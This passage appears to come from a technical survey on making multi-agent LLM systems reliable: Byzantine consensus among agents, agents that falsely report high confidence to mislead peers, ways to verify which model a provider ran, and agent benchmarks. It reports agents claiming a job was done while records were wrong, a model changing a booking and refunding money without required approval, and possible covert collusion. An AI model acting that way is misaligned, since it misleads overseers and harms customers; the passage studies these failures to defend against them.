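
GPT-5.2 failed every time with 15 pieces but nearly always succeeded with 16, so task length can't explain the failures. With 15 pieces, the puzzle contains steps that the model usually gets wrong. Similarly, a voting scheme that passes a company's test on one month's invoices might fail the next month because of a single unfamiliar layout.

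LEAD, which Pushkin and Abbé propose, is a form of escalation. It first asks the model for several predictions of the next move and accepts the answer if they all match. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The software discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote on the current move. Looking ahead slightly reduced o4-mini's accuracy on easy steps but improved it on the hardest ones, perhaps because a wrong move leads to contradictions later.

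LEAD still accepts a wrong answer, without looking ahead, when all its initial predictions agree on it. With 13 pieces, it starts with 13 predictions. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 13 predictions match that answer in 51% of cases. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a panel of several models might catch some of these errors, but the experiment did not test one.

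### Agents that try to agree by exchanging messages

MAKER's model calls never receive one another's answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that running agents separately on small steps also makes it harder for them to collude. However, models may still coordinate covertly.

When agents do exchange messages, a persuasive error can spread. Berdoz and colleagues studied a simple game in which agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. Agreement counted as valid only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

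Agents reached valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agents. The rate was 67.4% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. Groups of four reached valid agreement in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Just telling the larger model's agents that some participants might be malicious reduced valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones, so the faulty share ranged from one-ninth to one-third. Even one faulty agent made valid agreement collapse. The honest agents usually failed to finish, even though the faulty agents had to send the same message to everyone. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number.

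With up to three faulty agents, this group satisfies the rule that n must be at least 3f + 1. But the theorem guarantees only that some protocol will work, and a prompt asking models to cooperate is not such a protocol. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested adding part of such a protocol in software. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. Before each agent chose its next number, a filter sorted the proposals and removed the B highest and B lowest, where B was the number of faulty agents.

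In ten runs of each kind, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two faulty agents and from 30% to 100% with four. It also worked when it was set for more faulty agents than the group had. With the filter set for six, groups with zero, two or four faulty agents agreed in every run, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without it. Groups with no faulty agents benefited because they had fewer scattered numbers to consider.

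Such a filter could help agents agree on an invoice amount, because a program can sort numbers, but it has no direct equivalent for summaries or plans. The experiment also measured only whether the agents agreed, because no number was better than another.

### The claim of 85.7% faulty agents

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their protocol, CP-WBFT, works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence and breaks ties by number of supporters.

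The six "Byzantine" agents, meant to represent malicious participants, were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In one version, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini, the other six ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and all seven stated their own confidence. The researchers chose ten school mathematics problems because strong models tended to solve them and weak ones tended to fail. When every agent could communicate with every other, the agents' average accuracy before any exchange was 70%, or 49 right answers out of 70. At most ten of these came from the honest agent, so the other six were right at least 65% of the time. The protocol then answered nine of the ten problems correctly, but it answered only three of ten questions about safe responses correctly.

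In another version, a small classifier called a probe estimated each agent's confidence from the internal activity of its model. The initial accuracy was 14.3%, equivalent to one right answer among seven agents. After the exchange, all seven had the right answer to all ten questions. The researchers had trained the probes on examples labelled right or wrong, and in separate tests the probes classified 84% to 95% of answers correctly. The protocol could find the one right answer because it already had a fairly good detector of right answers. Ten questions is also a very small sample, since a system that was right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

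### Why these results don't break the one-third bound

The one-third bound concerns the worst possible attack. If a third or more of the participants are faulty, every protocol can be defeated by some strategy, but the faulty agents in a given system may not use it. In Anand and Pappas's experiment, the filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit because the faulty agents, which were not told about the filter, had instructions to propose the very high or very low numbers that it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by choosing numbers within the honest agents' range.

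The theorem also concerns private values that nobody else can check, but the answers to many questions put to language models can be checked. If six agents report that 8,051 is prime and one reports that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication and accept the lone agent's answer. A reliable test of answers removes the need for an honest majority, as long as one right answer reaches the recipient. CP-WBFT's probes are an imperfect test of this kind.

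Neither explanation is much reassurance for a company that lets outside agents post to its ledger, because an attacker can study the protocol, and a payment amount may be impossible to check without the original documents.

### Faulty agents that lie about their confidence

A dishonest agent can easily attack CP-WBFT by reporting high confidence in a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding an agent that sent stored responses from a weak model and always reported a confidence of 1.0. They compared CP-WBFT with their own score-and-filter protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the senders' stated confidence.

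Each group had seven agents, in most cases four on a strong model, two on a weaker one and one attacker. The test on HMMT, a mathematics competition, used four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three attackers. The table covers groups in which every agent could communicate with every other. The last two columns show how often the majority of all seven agents was right after six rounds.

| Questions | Strong agents before any messages | Majority after CP-WBFT | Majority after SAC |
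|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

One agent with false confidence could mislead nearly a whole group, including agents that had started with the right answer. SAC prevented most of this damage. But in several rows it did little more than preserve the accuracy of a single strong agent, and in the HMMT test it did worse than a simple vote would have. All four honest agents began that test with the right answer to every problem, so a majority of the seven agents was right before they exchanged any messages. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was wrong on 6.7% of the problems.

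SAC also requires 91 calls per question, while a plain vote would need seven. Each of its seven agents answers once, then makes two calls in each of six rounds, one to score its neighbours and one to revise its answer. A company that can count the votes itself would therefore need evidence that the exchange improves the answers before paying for the extra calls.

The comparison favours SAC because the attack targets the self-reported scores that only CP-WBFT uses. An attacker facing SAC would instead try to write a wrong answer that other agents rate highly, which Lee and colleagues did not test. They acknowledge that an overconfident honest agent might give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer.

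### Choosing an answer without a leader

In many consensus protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on whether to accept it. A faulty leader can waste a round, and a mediocre proposal may pass even when another agent has a better answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Worker agents answer in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency and agreement with known facts.

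The system uses a geometric median to combine the evaluators' scores. It treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space, then finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. A few extreme scores move this location much less than they would move an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park give 64 for a protocol in which two-thirds of the agents must accept the leader's answer and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. For these two figures, they assumed that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way down the list of answers under the two-thirds rule and about halfway down under the majority rule. Those are the weakest answers likely to win enough votes, so the comparison shows how leader-based voting does when the leader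 is poor. It doesn't show whether scoring beats a plain vote for the most common answer.

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus regardless of how many agents were faulty. In simulations of the leader-based protocols, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents, because Jo and Park assumed that the faulty agents became leaders one after another.

Jo and Park also tested how many dishonest evaluators the system could withstand on one question. Eight evaluators were honest, and the others gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, still a minority of the 15. The median limits how far a minority can move the scores, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking when honest evaluators disagree widely.

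The honest evaluators also made mistakes on the same question, giving one wrong answer a higher combined score than two of the right ones. That answer was probably easy to recognize, since Jo and Park created faulty workers by inserting advertisements into their responses and changing numbers at random. A plausible answer with one altered figure would be a harder test.

### Auditing the reasoning behind the votes

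A vote ignores the agents' reasoning, which may show that the minority is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, software that uses this reasoning. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree, which branches where the agents diverge. At each branching point, a judge model receives the steps that the agents shared and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

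Suppose three agents read the same invoice and two of them add tax to a total that already includes it. A majority vote would accept their wrong total. The auditor would compare the step that adds tax with the one that doesn't and could check both against the invoice's wording.

Judges tend to favour the more popular branch, so Yang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying levels of support. This training requires questions with known answers. AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four ways of organizing the agents and four sets of questions. The gain was smaller when the agents were already accurate. On school mathematics problems, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model.

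Any method that can overrule a majority will sometimes overrule a correct one. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer when the majority was right, and when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right.

| Method and questions | Majority right | Only a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge, school mathematics | 89.6% | 6.7% |
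| AgentAuditor, school mathematics | 97.3% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary judge, competition mathematics | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor, competition mathematics | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether an audit helps therefore depends on how often the majority is wrong while a minority is right. On school mathematics, AgentAuditor gains more than it loses if there is at least one such question for every 24 the majority gets right. On competition mathematics, it needs about one for every ten. The ordinary judge is a model that reads each agent's full reasoning. On school mathematics, it would need about three such questions for every two the majority gets right. In the paper's main tests, this judge was less accurate than a vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

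AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge and 2,046 for a model that solved the problem again. A vote uses no tokens beyond those in the agents' own answers. The audit can't recover a right answer that no agent found, and it has little to compare when all the agents reason in the same way. A dishonest agent might also manipulate it by writing convincing steps towards a false conclusion.

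Records of what tools returned are harder to dispute than an agent's reasoning. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instructs the model that combines several agents' work to "count evidence, not trajectories", where a trajectory is the record of one agent's run. A single run with a clear tool result can therefore outweigh many that reached another answer by reasoning alone. For example, an agent that found the purchase order for $1,480 could overrule four that inferred $1,840 from a smudged scan. But an agent that forged a tool result could also overrule the other four, so the rule needs authenticated tool receipts like those discussed earlier.

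## Measurements of re-execution, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A panel of different models reduces shared mistakes only if each operator runs the model that the company is paying for. An operator that secretly uses a cheaper model may still read most invoices correctly, so the company might not detect the switch from its votes for months. To check which model ran, the company can have someone repeat the computation, rely on trusted hardware, or ask for a cryptographic proof. These methods don't check whether the output is correct, so if the declared model misreads an invoice, a faithful rerun will repeat the mistake.

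Honest providers also deliver faulty service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that made replies worse for weeks before anyone detected it. It also cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

### Why honest reruns differ

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of additions therefore affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

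These tiny differences matter when two candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores. Even without random sampling, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, rounding can decide which token that is. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the replies from two runs may then diverge completely. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, without random sampling, and got 80 different replies.

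Two honest operators can submit different hashes for the same job, so slashing the deposit of any operator whose hash doesn't match would punish some honest ones. AgentCity's first tier, which relies on hashes and proofs, is meant for deterministic output, so it doesn't suit an ordinary model call unless the operators make the call repeatable.

### Repeatable inference

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes inference (running a trained model) repeatable by fixing everything that could change the rounding. Each request specifies the chip type, the driver, the software version and a seed for any random choices. The code also adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is.

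The test used two servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs and 1,000 prompts. Each run produced a hash computed from the prompt, the model's scores for candidate tokens, and the tokens it chose. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. No hashes matched between an H100 and an older A100, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Since the hash covers the scores, the 0% match rate doesn't measure how often the text differed.

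Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the team made sure error correction was on. The repeatable matrix multiplication code ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library, though this doesn't measure the whole service's speed. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) cites a much larger slowdown of 58% to 98% on a single GPU for Verde, another system with reproducible arithmetic.

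All the operators and verifiers of a job must use the same type of chip. Every copy then makes the same mistakes, as with BOINC's matched machines, so the results are easy to compare but the reruns are not independent votes.

### Comparison within a tolerance

The other remedy is to tolerate small differences and look for larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues rely on how most serving software samples tokens, which is to add a random number to each candidate token's score and pick the one with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier share the random seed, they add the same numbers, so any disagreement should come only from rounding.

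The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished reply. At each position, it subtracts the total of the token that the provider returned from the highest total. This gap is zero if the provider returned the token with the highest total. Suppose the trusted copy gives "4" a total of 12.31 and "8" a total of 12.30. If the provider returned "8", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the total for "8" were 7.20, the gap would be 5.11, and rounding would be a very unlikely cause. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with what honest servers produce.

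More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Using 300 tokens, the method separated honest output from that of a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money, with an AUC above 0.999. This means a randomly chosen 4-bit batch would score higher than a randomly chosen honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four deviations in one test, including a wrong seed and slightly more random sampling. The slightly more random sampling was harder to detect for a Qwen3 model, because honest A100 and H200 servers already differed more from each other.

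A single invoice provides little data for the method. If each answer has 20 tokens, the company needs 15 invoices to collect 300. Averaging could also hide a change an operator made to one amount, although one very large gap would be suspicious by itself, and some versions of the score give such gaps more weight.

A related method needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the verifier recomputes it. But a match shows only that the declared model processed the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, or by hand, then run the declared model over it once to produce matching fingerprints. Comparing tokens is a better defence against this because it tests whether the declared model would have chosen them.

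In both methods, the verifier needs the model's weights. Anyone can get these for an open model, but the provider of a closed model would have to give them to an auditor.

### Accept unless challenged

Repeating every computation at least doubles its cost. EigenAI instead accepts each result provisionally and reruns it only if someone objects. The protocol has four stages:

1. The operator locks up a deposit, runs the model, and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output with a signed receipt.
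2. For a fixed period, the challenge window, anyone can dispute the result.
3. If someone does, a randomly chosen committee reruns the request inside secure hardware, which keeps the data private, and each member compares the new output with the old one byte by byte.
4. If at least two-thirds of the committee find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the challenger and committee share part of it.

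A single honest watcher can start a challenge, but the committee decides the outcome. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the total stake. Cheating loses money on average only if the probability of a successful challenge exceeds G/(G + S), where G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit at risk.

The challenge window delays any step that the company can't easily reverse, such as a ledger entry.

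### Verifiers who stop checking

If one output in 10,000 is fraudulent, a verifier that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and avoids the work of checking. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. A credible threat of detection makes it worse by leaving less fraud to find. Watchers in a challenge protocol have the same problem if they earn a reward only when they catch someone. EigenAI addresses this by funding small random audits from user fees.

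One remedy is to occasionally give verifiers an output that is known to be wrong and penalize any verifier that approves it. This applies Sarmenta's spot-check to the verifiers themselves. If one job in 200 has a planted error, a verifier that approves everything without checking has a 95% chance of approving at least one planted error within 600 jobs. The planted errors must resemble real fraud. Garbled text would catch a verifier that does nothing, but not one that runs a quick check for nonsense without running the model.

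Another remedy is to demand something that only the real computation produces. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires each verifier to submit its verdict along with some of the model's internal values, which are chosen by a random draw that anyone can audit. Verifiers first commit to their answers with a hash and reveal them later, so none can copy another's. A program on a blockchain then compares the values, allowing for rounding, and penalizes verifiers whose values differ too much. Jobs also look the same to a worker whether it is answering a request or checking someone else's answer.

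Small committees add a further risk, because if 30% of all verifiers are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 16% of the time. VeriLLM therefore allows one appeal to a newly drawn group. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the option to appeal is enough to make honest voting the only stable strategy, provided most verifiers in the network are honest. Real operators may not behave as the model assumes.

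#### Whether checking costs 1%

Wang and colleagues report that verification takes about 1% of the computing resources that inference does. It takes less because a model has to generate a reply one token at a time, while a verifier already has the whole text and can process it in parallel. This parallel pass, called prefill, is also how a model reads an ordinary prompt.

The 1% figure depends heavily on the task. The paper's formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and the output, so it gives 1% only when the output is 99 times as long as the prompt. For an invoice of 3,000 tokens and an answer of 60, it gives 98%. Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. At that rate, checking a long reply to a short prompt would take between a fifth and a third as long as producing it.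 For invoice extraction, where most of the computation goes into reading the document, a check would take nearly as long as the original call.

### Secure hardware

A signed attestation from a secure processor removes the need for a rerun. In measurements that Song cites, running a model in the processor's protected mode on an H100 reduced throughput by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time and by 2.9% when it handled 64, probably because a busy server spreads the fixed overhead of protection over more requests. Both overheads are far smaller than that of running the model a second time.

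This method requires the customer to trust the chip maker. The signature is only as reliable as the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or other physical traces. The method also limits the provider to particular chips. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Physical access is another weakness, since the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine. Researchers have published attacks that recover secrets by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. An attacker who obtains a signing key this way can sign statements about programs that never ran. This would be harder to do unnoticed in a guarded data centre than on an anonymous operator's home server, so attestation deserves less weight on a network that anyone can join.

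### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Anyone can then check the proof that comes with each reply, without trusting a chip maker or running the model again.

Checking can take much less computation than running the model because a random test can confirm a large calculation. To check that matrices A and B multiply to C, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications instead of the 125 billion needed to recompute AB by the standard method, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems for language models extend this idea so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

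Cryptographic proofs greatly increase the provider's work because the provider has to commit to the intermediate values of the computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion of these values for one 16,384-token sequence through a 32-billion-parameter model. The provider must also replace the model's rounded arithmetic with an exact integer version, because proof systems work with whole numbers.

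#### From minutes for small models to minutes for large ones

Early cryptographic proof systems were very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds per pass for one with 13 billion. They repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but one pass can cover a whole finished reply. Solberg's comparison with zkLLM works out only if the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens, in which case proving a reply of that length would take 13 minutes.

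Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which was tested on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

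Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, is done once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve handles requests of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and a full batch takes almost four minutes.

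Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at about 71 to 93 times the prefill time on a conventional server. Constantin gives nearly the same range, but relative to running the model normally. The multiple should be smaller for generated text, because generation is slower than prefill. Even so, a company could afford such proofs for only a small share of its agents' steps.

#### What FlashProve and Sable prove

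Solberg, who developed a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default covers only one output token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. Solberg adds that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and if the provider cut a reply short, it would accept the reply as complete.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random sampling and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds, or about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Across Sable's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. But the proof is over 130 megabytes and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

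Both systems prove the integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the model that providers normally serve. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The effect on quality can be small, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. But a provider can't serve replies with its usual software and prove them later, because many would contain a token that the integer version would not have chosen.

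FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main guarantees in the proof checker Lean, which gives some assurance that its cryptographic proofs show what they are meant to show. According to Pogorelec, the developers do not promise that the Lean version, the paper and the running code all match, so an error in the code could still let a false proof through.

#### Proving a sample of the computation

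Proving only part of the computation is much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference. The method's security depends on the assumption that different models produce clearly different internal values, which the paper supports with experiments. A single check may miss fraud, so the method is better suited to repeated audits.

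FlashProve-Next, an independent project, applies sampling to the arithmetic that providers use. The server records values while it runs, and a separate program later proves that randomly selected operations were correct to within rounding error. In a test on a model with 4 billion parameters, recording reduced throughput by 1% to 13%.

Proving is still slow. Proving a short reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as producing the reply. That multiple isn't comparable with FlashProve's, because the baseline here is a GPU that serves one request at a time, which wastes most of its capacity. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies. By the same measure, this would still roughly double the amount of computing and, like other random checks, would miss most one-off fraud.

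With the default settings, the guarantee also allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens. Tighter limits need more samples because a cheating provider can retry until the random selection misses the bad parts. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work. The design targets providers that save money by substituting or degrading the model, which affects most of the computation. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output, and changing $1,480 to $1,840 alters only two digits.

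### A valid proof of an inflated model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof does not establish how much computation produced an answer. When the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the declared architecture gives this output with some committed set of weights, which the provider chooses.

A provider can sell a small model as a large one by adding layers that have no effect. Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the values it receives, so a layer whose weights make the correction zero passes the values through unchanged. The enlarged model has the declared number of layers and parameters but gives the same answers as the small one. The provider can serve customers with the small model and later prove the same answers for the large one. Another construction makes the model wider by copying its values, so that the extra width contributes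 nothing.

The attack does not break the cryptography, and it fails if the weights are public or the customer can tie the commitment to a known model. Protection therefore depends on who published the commitment. If the model's developer published it, a proof can expose a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but if the developer exaggerated the model's size, the proof will appear to confirm the false claim. Tests of the model's ability might still reveal the exaggeration, and for invoices the company should care more about measured accuracy than parameter count.

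### Costs, trust and the remaining gaps

The figures in the table come from different models and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Added cost | Added delay | Whom the customer must trust | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable inference with a full rerun | One more run, plus a small loss of speed | One more run | Whoever does the rerun | The declared model and settings give exactly this output |
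| DiFR's comparison of tokens | One parallel pass per audited reply | None if the audit comes later | A verifier with the weights | A batch of replies fits the declared model and settings |
| EigenAI's challenge protocol | Little unless someone objects | The challenge window | An active watcher, holders of two-thirds of the stake, the chip maker | Nobody successfully disputed the output in time |
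| VeriLLM's paid verifiers | 1% claimed, far more for long prompts | One parallel pass, plus any appeal | Most verifiers in the network | Internal values fit the declared model |
| Secure hardware on an H100 | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput | Little | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | The declared program ran |
| FlashProve | About 71 to 93 times prefill | Almost 4 minutes per full batch, plus 17 seconds to check | The publisher of the commitment, the authors of the code | By default, the committed integer model gives this next token |
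| Sable | 41 to 50 times inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, plus at least 19 to check | The same | The committed integer model gives this whole reply |
| FlashProve-Next | About 103 times inference per proved reply | About 9.5 minutes for a small model | The same | More than half of the computation and tokens followed the declared rules |

For routine steps, only two of the options here add much less computing than running the step again and don't delay the next step: secure hardware and occasional audits by token comparison. Full cryptographic proofs make sense when one reply is worth far more than the computing used to produce it and the parties trust neither each other nor a common auditor.

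All these methods take the model's input as given, and much of an agent's input comes from tools. EigenAI lets a request include a Merkle root over the documents and tool outputs that the model received, so a verifier can rerun the model on the same material. But if the operator forged a document, such as a bank file, before hashing it, the rerun will still match. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next does not protect against false tool outputs.

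Repeating the tool call often doesn't work as a check. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, so an honest operator could fail the comparison unless the company stores a copy of each page. Actions such as ledger entries can't safely be repeated, so they still need tool receipts and a separate check of the result.

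## Observations of agent systems in use, including human review

An agent can make valid tool calls and report success but still leave the wrong records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a support agent that told a hotel guest it had added a quiet-room request to a booking, although the booking's special-requests field was still empty. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a test environment for business agents, to measure such failures. It grades agents on the records they leave, not on what they write (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*).

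### Clean endings and wrong records

For each run, ThinkingBox gives the agent a fresh copy of a fictional company's database, a written policy, a set of tools and a simulated customer who supplies details only when asked. When the conversation ends, a program hashes the database and compares the result with the hash of the required final state. The agent may work in any order, but a missing change, a wrong value or an extra change fails the run. A matching hash shows correctness here because the designers worked out the right final state in advance.

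In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, covering retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two internal support desks. For 12 of the models, which failed 79,853 of 121,680 runs, they also worked out how many of the failed runs a weaker check would have accepted.

| Weaker check (each adds to the one above) | Failed runs it would accept | Share of all failures |
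|---|---|---|
| The agent ends with a final message and no open question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| It made at least one tool call that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| Its last tool call returned no error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

Even if the strictest of these checks had accepted all 41,827 successful runs, 56% of the runs it accepted would have been wrong. Weak models raise this figure, but even Claude Opus 5, the most accurate model in the test, failed 33.5% of its runs. If two-thirds of those failures also passed the check, about a quarter of its accepted runs would be wrong.

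Agents made an unwanted extra change in 43% of the failed runs and omitted a required one in 25%. In about 80% of failures, on average across models, the agent never recovered from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Li and colleagues check for tool errors first and assign each failure to the first category that fits, which raises that category's share. The error presumably often came before the last call, since so many failed runs ended without an error. An orchestrator could search a step's whole log for unresolved errors before accepting the step. It would have to allow for errors that the agent later repaired, because even Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run.

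Some of the failures may be due to the simulated customer rather than the agents. In about 10% of conversations with follow-up questions, an audit by language models flagged a reply from the customer that the task's facts did not support. Human reviewers confirmed only some of the flagged replies they examined.

### What a rerun can repair

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs and failed 106 in all 20. If every task were equally hard for it, it would almost never pass the same task 20 times in a row. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the share of each model's failures that came from tasks it never passed.

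| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Share of failures on tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 22% |

Rerunning Claude Opus 5 and taking a vote could not fix most of its failures. Kimi-K3 fails more often but less predictably, so reruns could help it more if a reliable check can identify a successful attempt. Each attempt would also need its own copy of the company's database, as in the benchmark, to avoid duplicate refunds.

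ThinkingBox's check can also supply the reward for training. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a customer who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking to a different room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and marked the request as solved. After training on tasks outside the benchmark, the model did not change the booking in any of 20 attempts. The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107.

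Training a model against a check may also teach it to exploit whatever the check doesn't cover. The program doesn't check the agent's final message on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that updated the records correctly but then described them incorrectly to the customer would pass.

The larger limitation is that the benchmark has an answer key. Its tasks are synthetic, and each has exactly one acceptable final state. A company has no correct version of its ledger to compare against, but it can still check rules, such as a requirement that every booking change above a certain price has a matching approval record.

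### Missing checks and mistaken ones

The best-known classification of failures in teams of agents is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which has 14 failure types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the original shares, from more than 200 run records across seven frameworks: 41.8% of failures concerned specification, 36.9% misalignment between agents and 21.3% verification of the task. Better checks might have prevented more than 21.3% of the failures, because a good check could also have stopped an error that began with an ambiguous instruction.

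*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST now covers 1,642 run records, labelled by a language model. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checks at handoffs between agents, notes that the percentages have changed between revisions, so the 21.3% figure applies only to the original sample.

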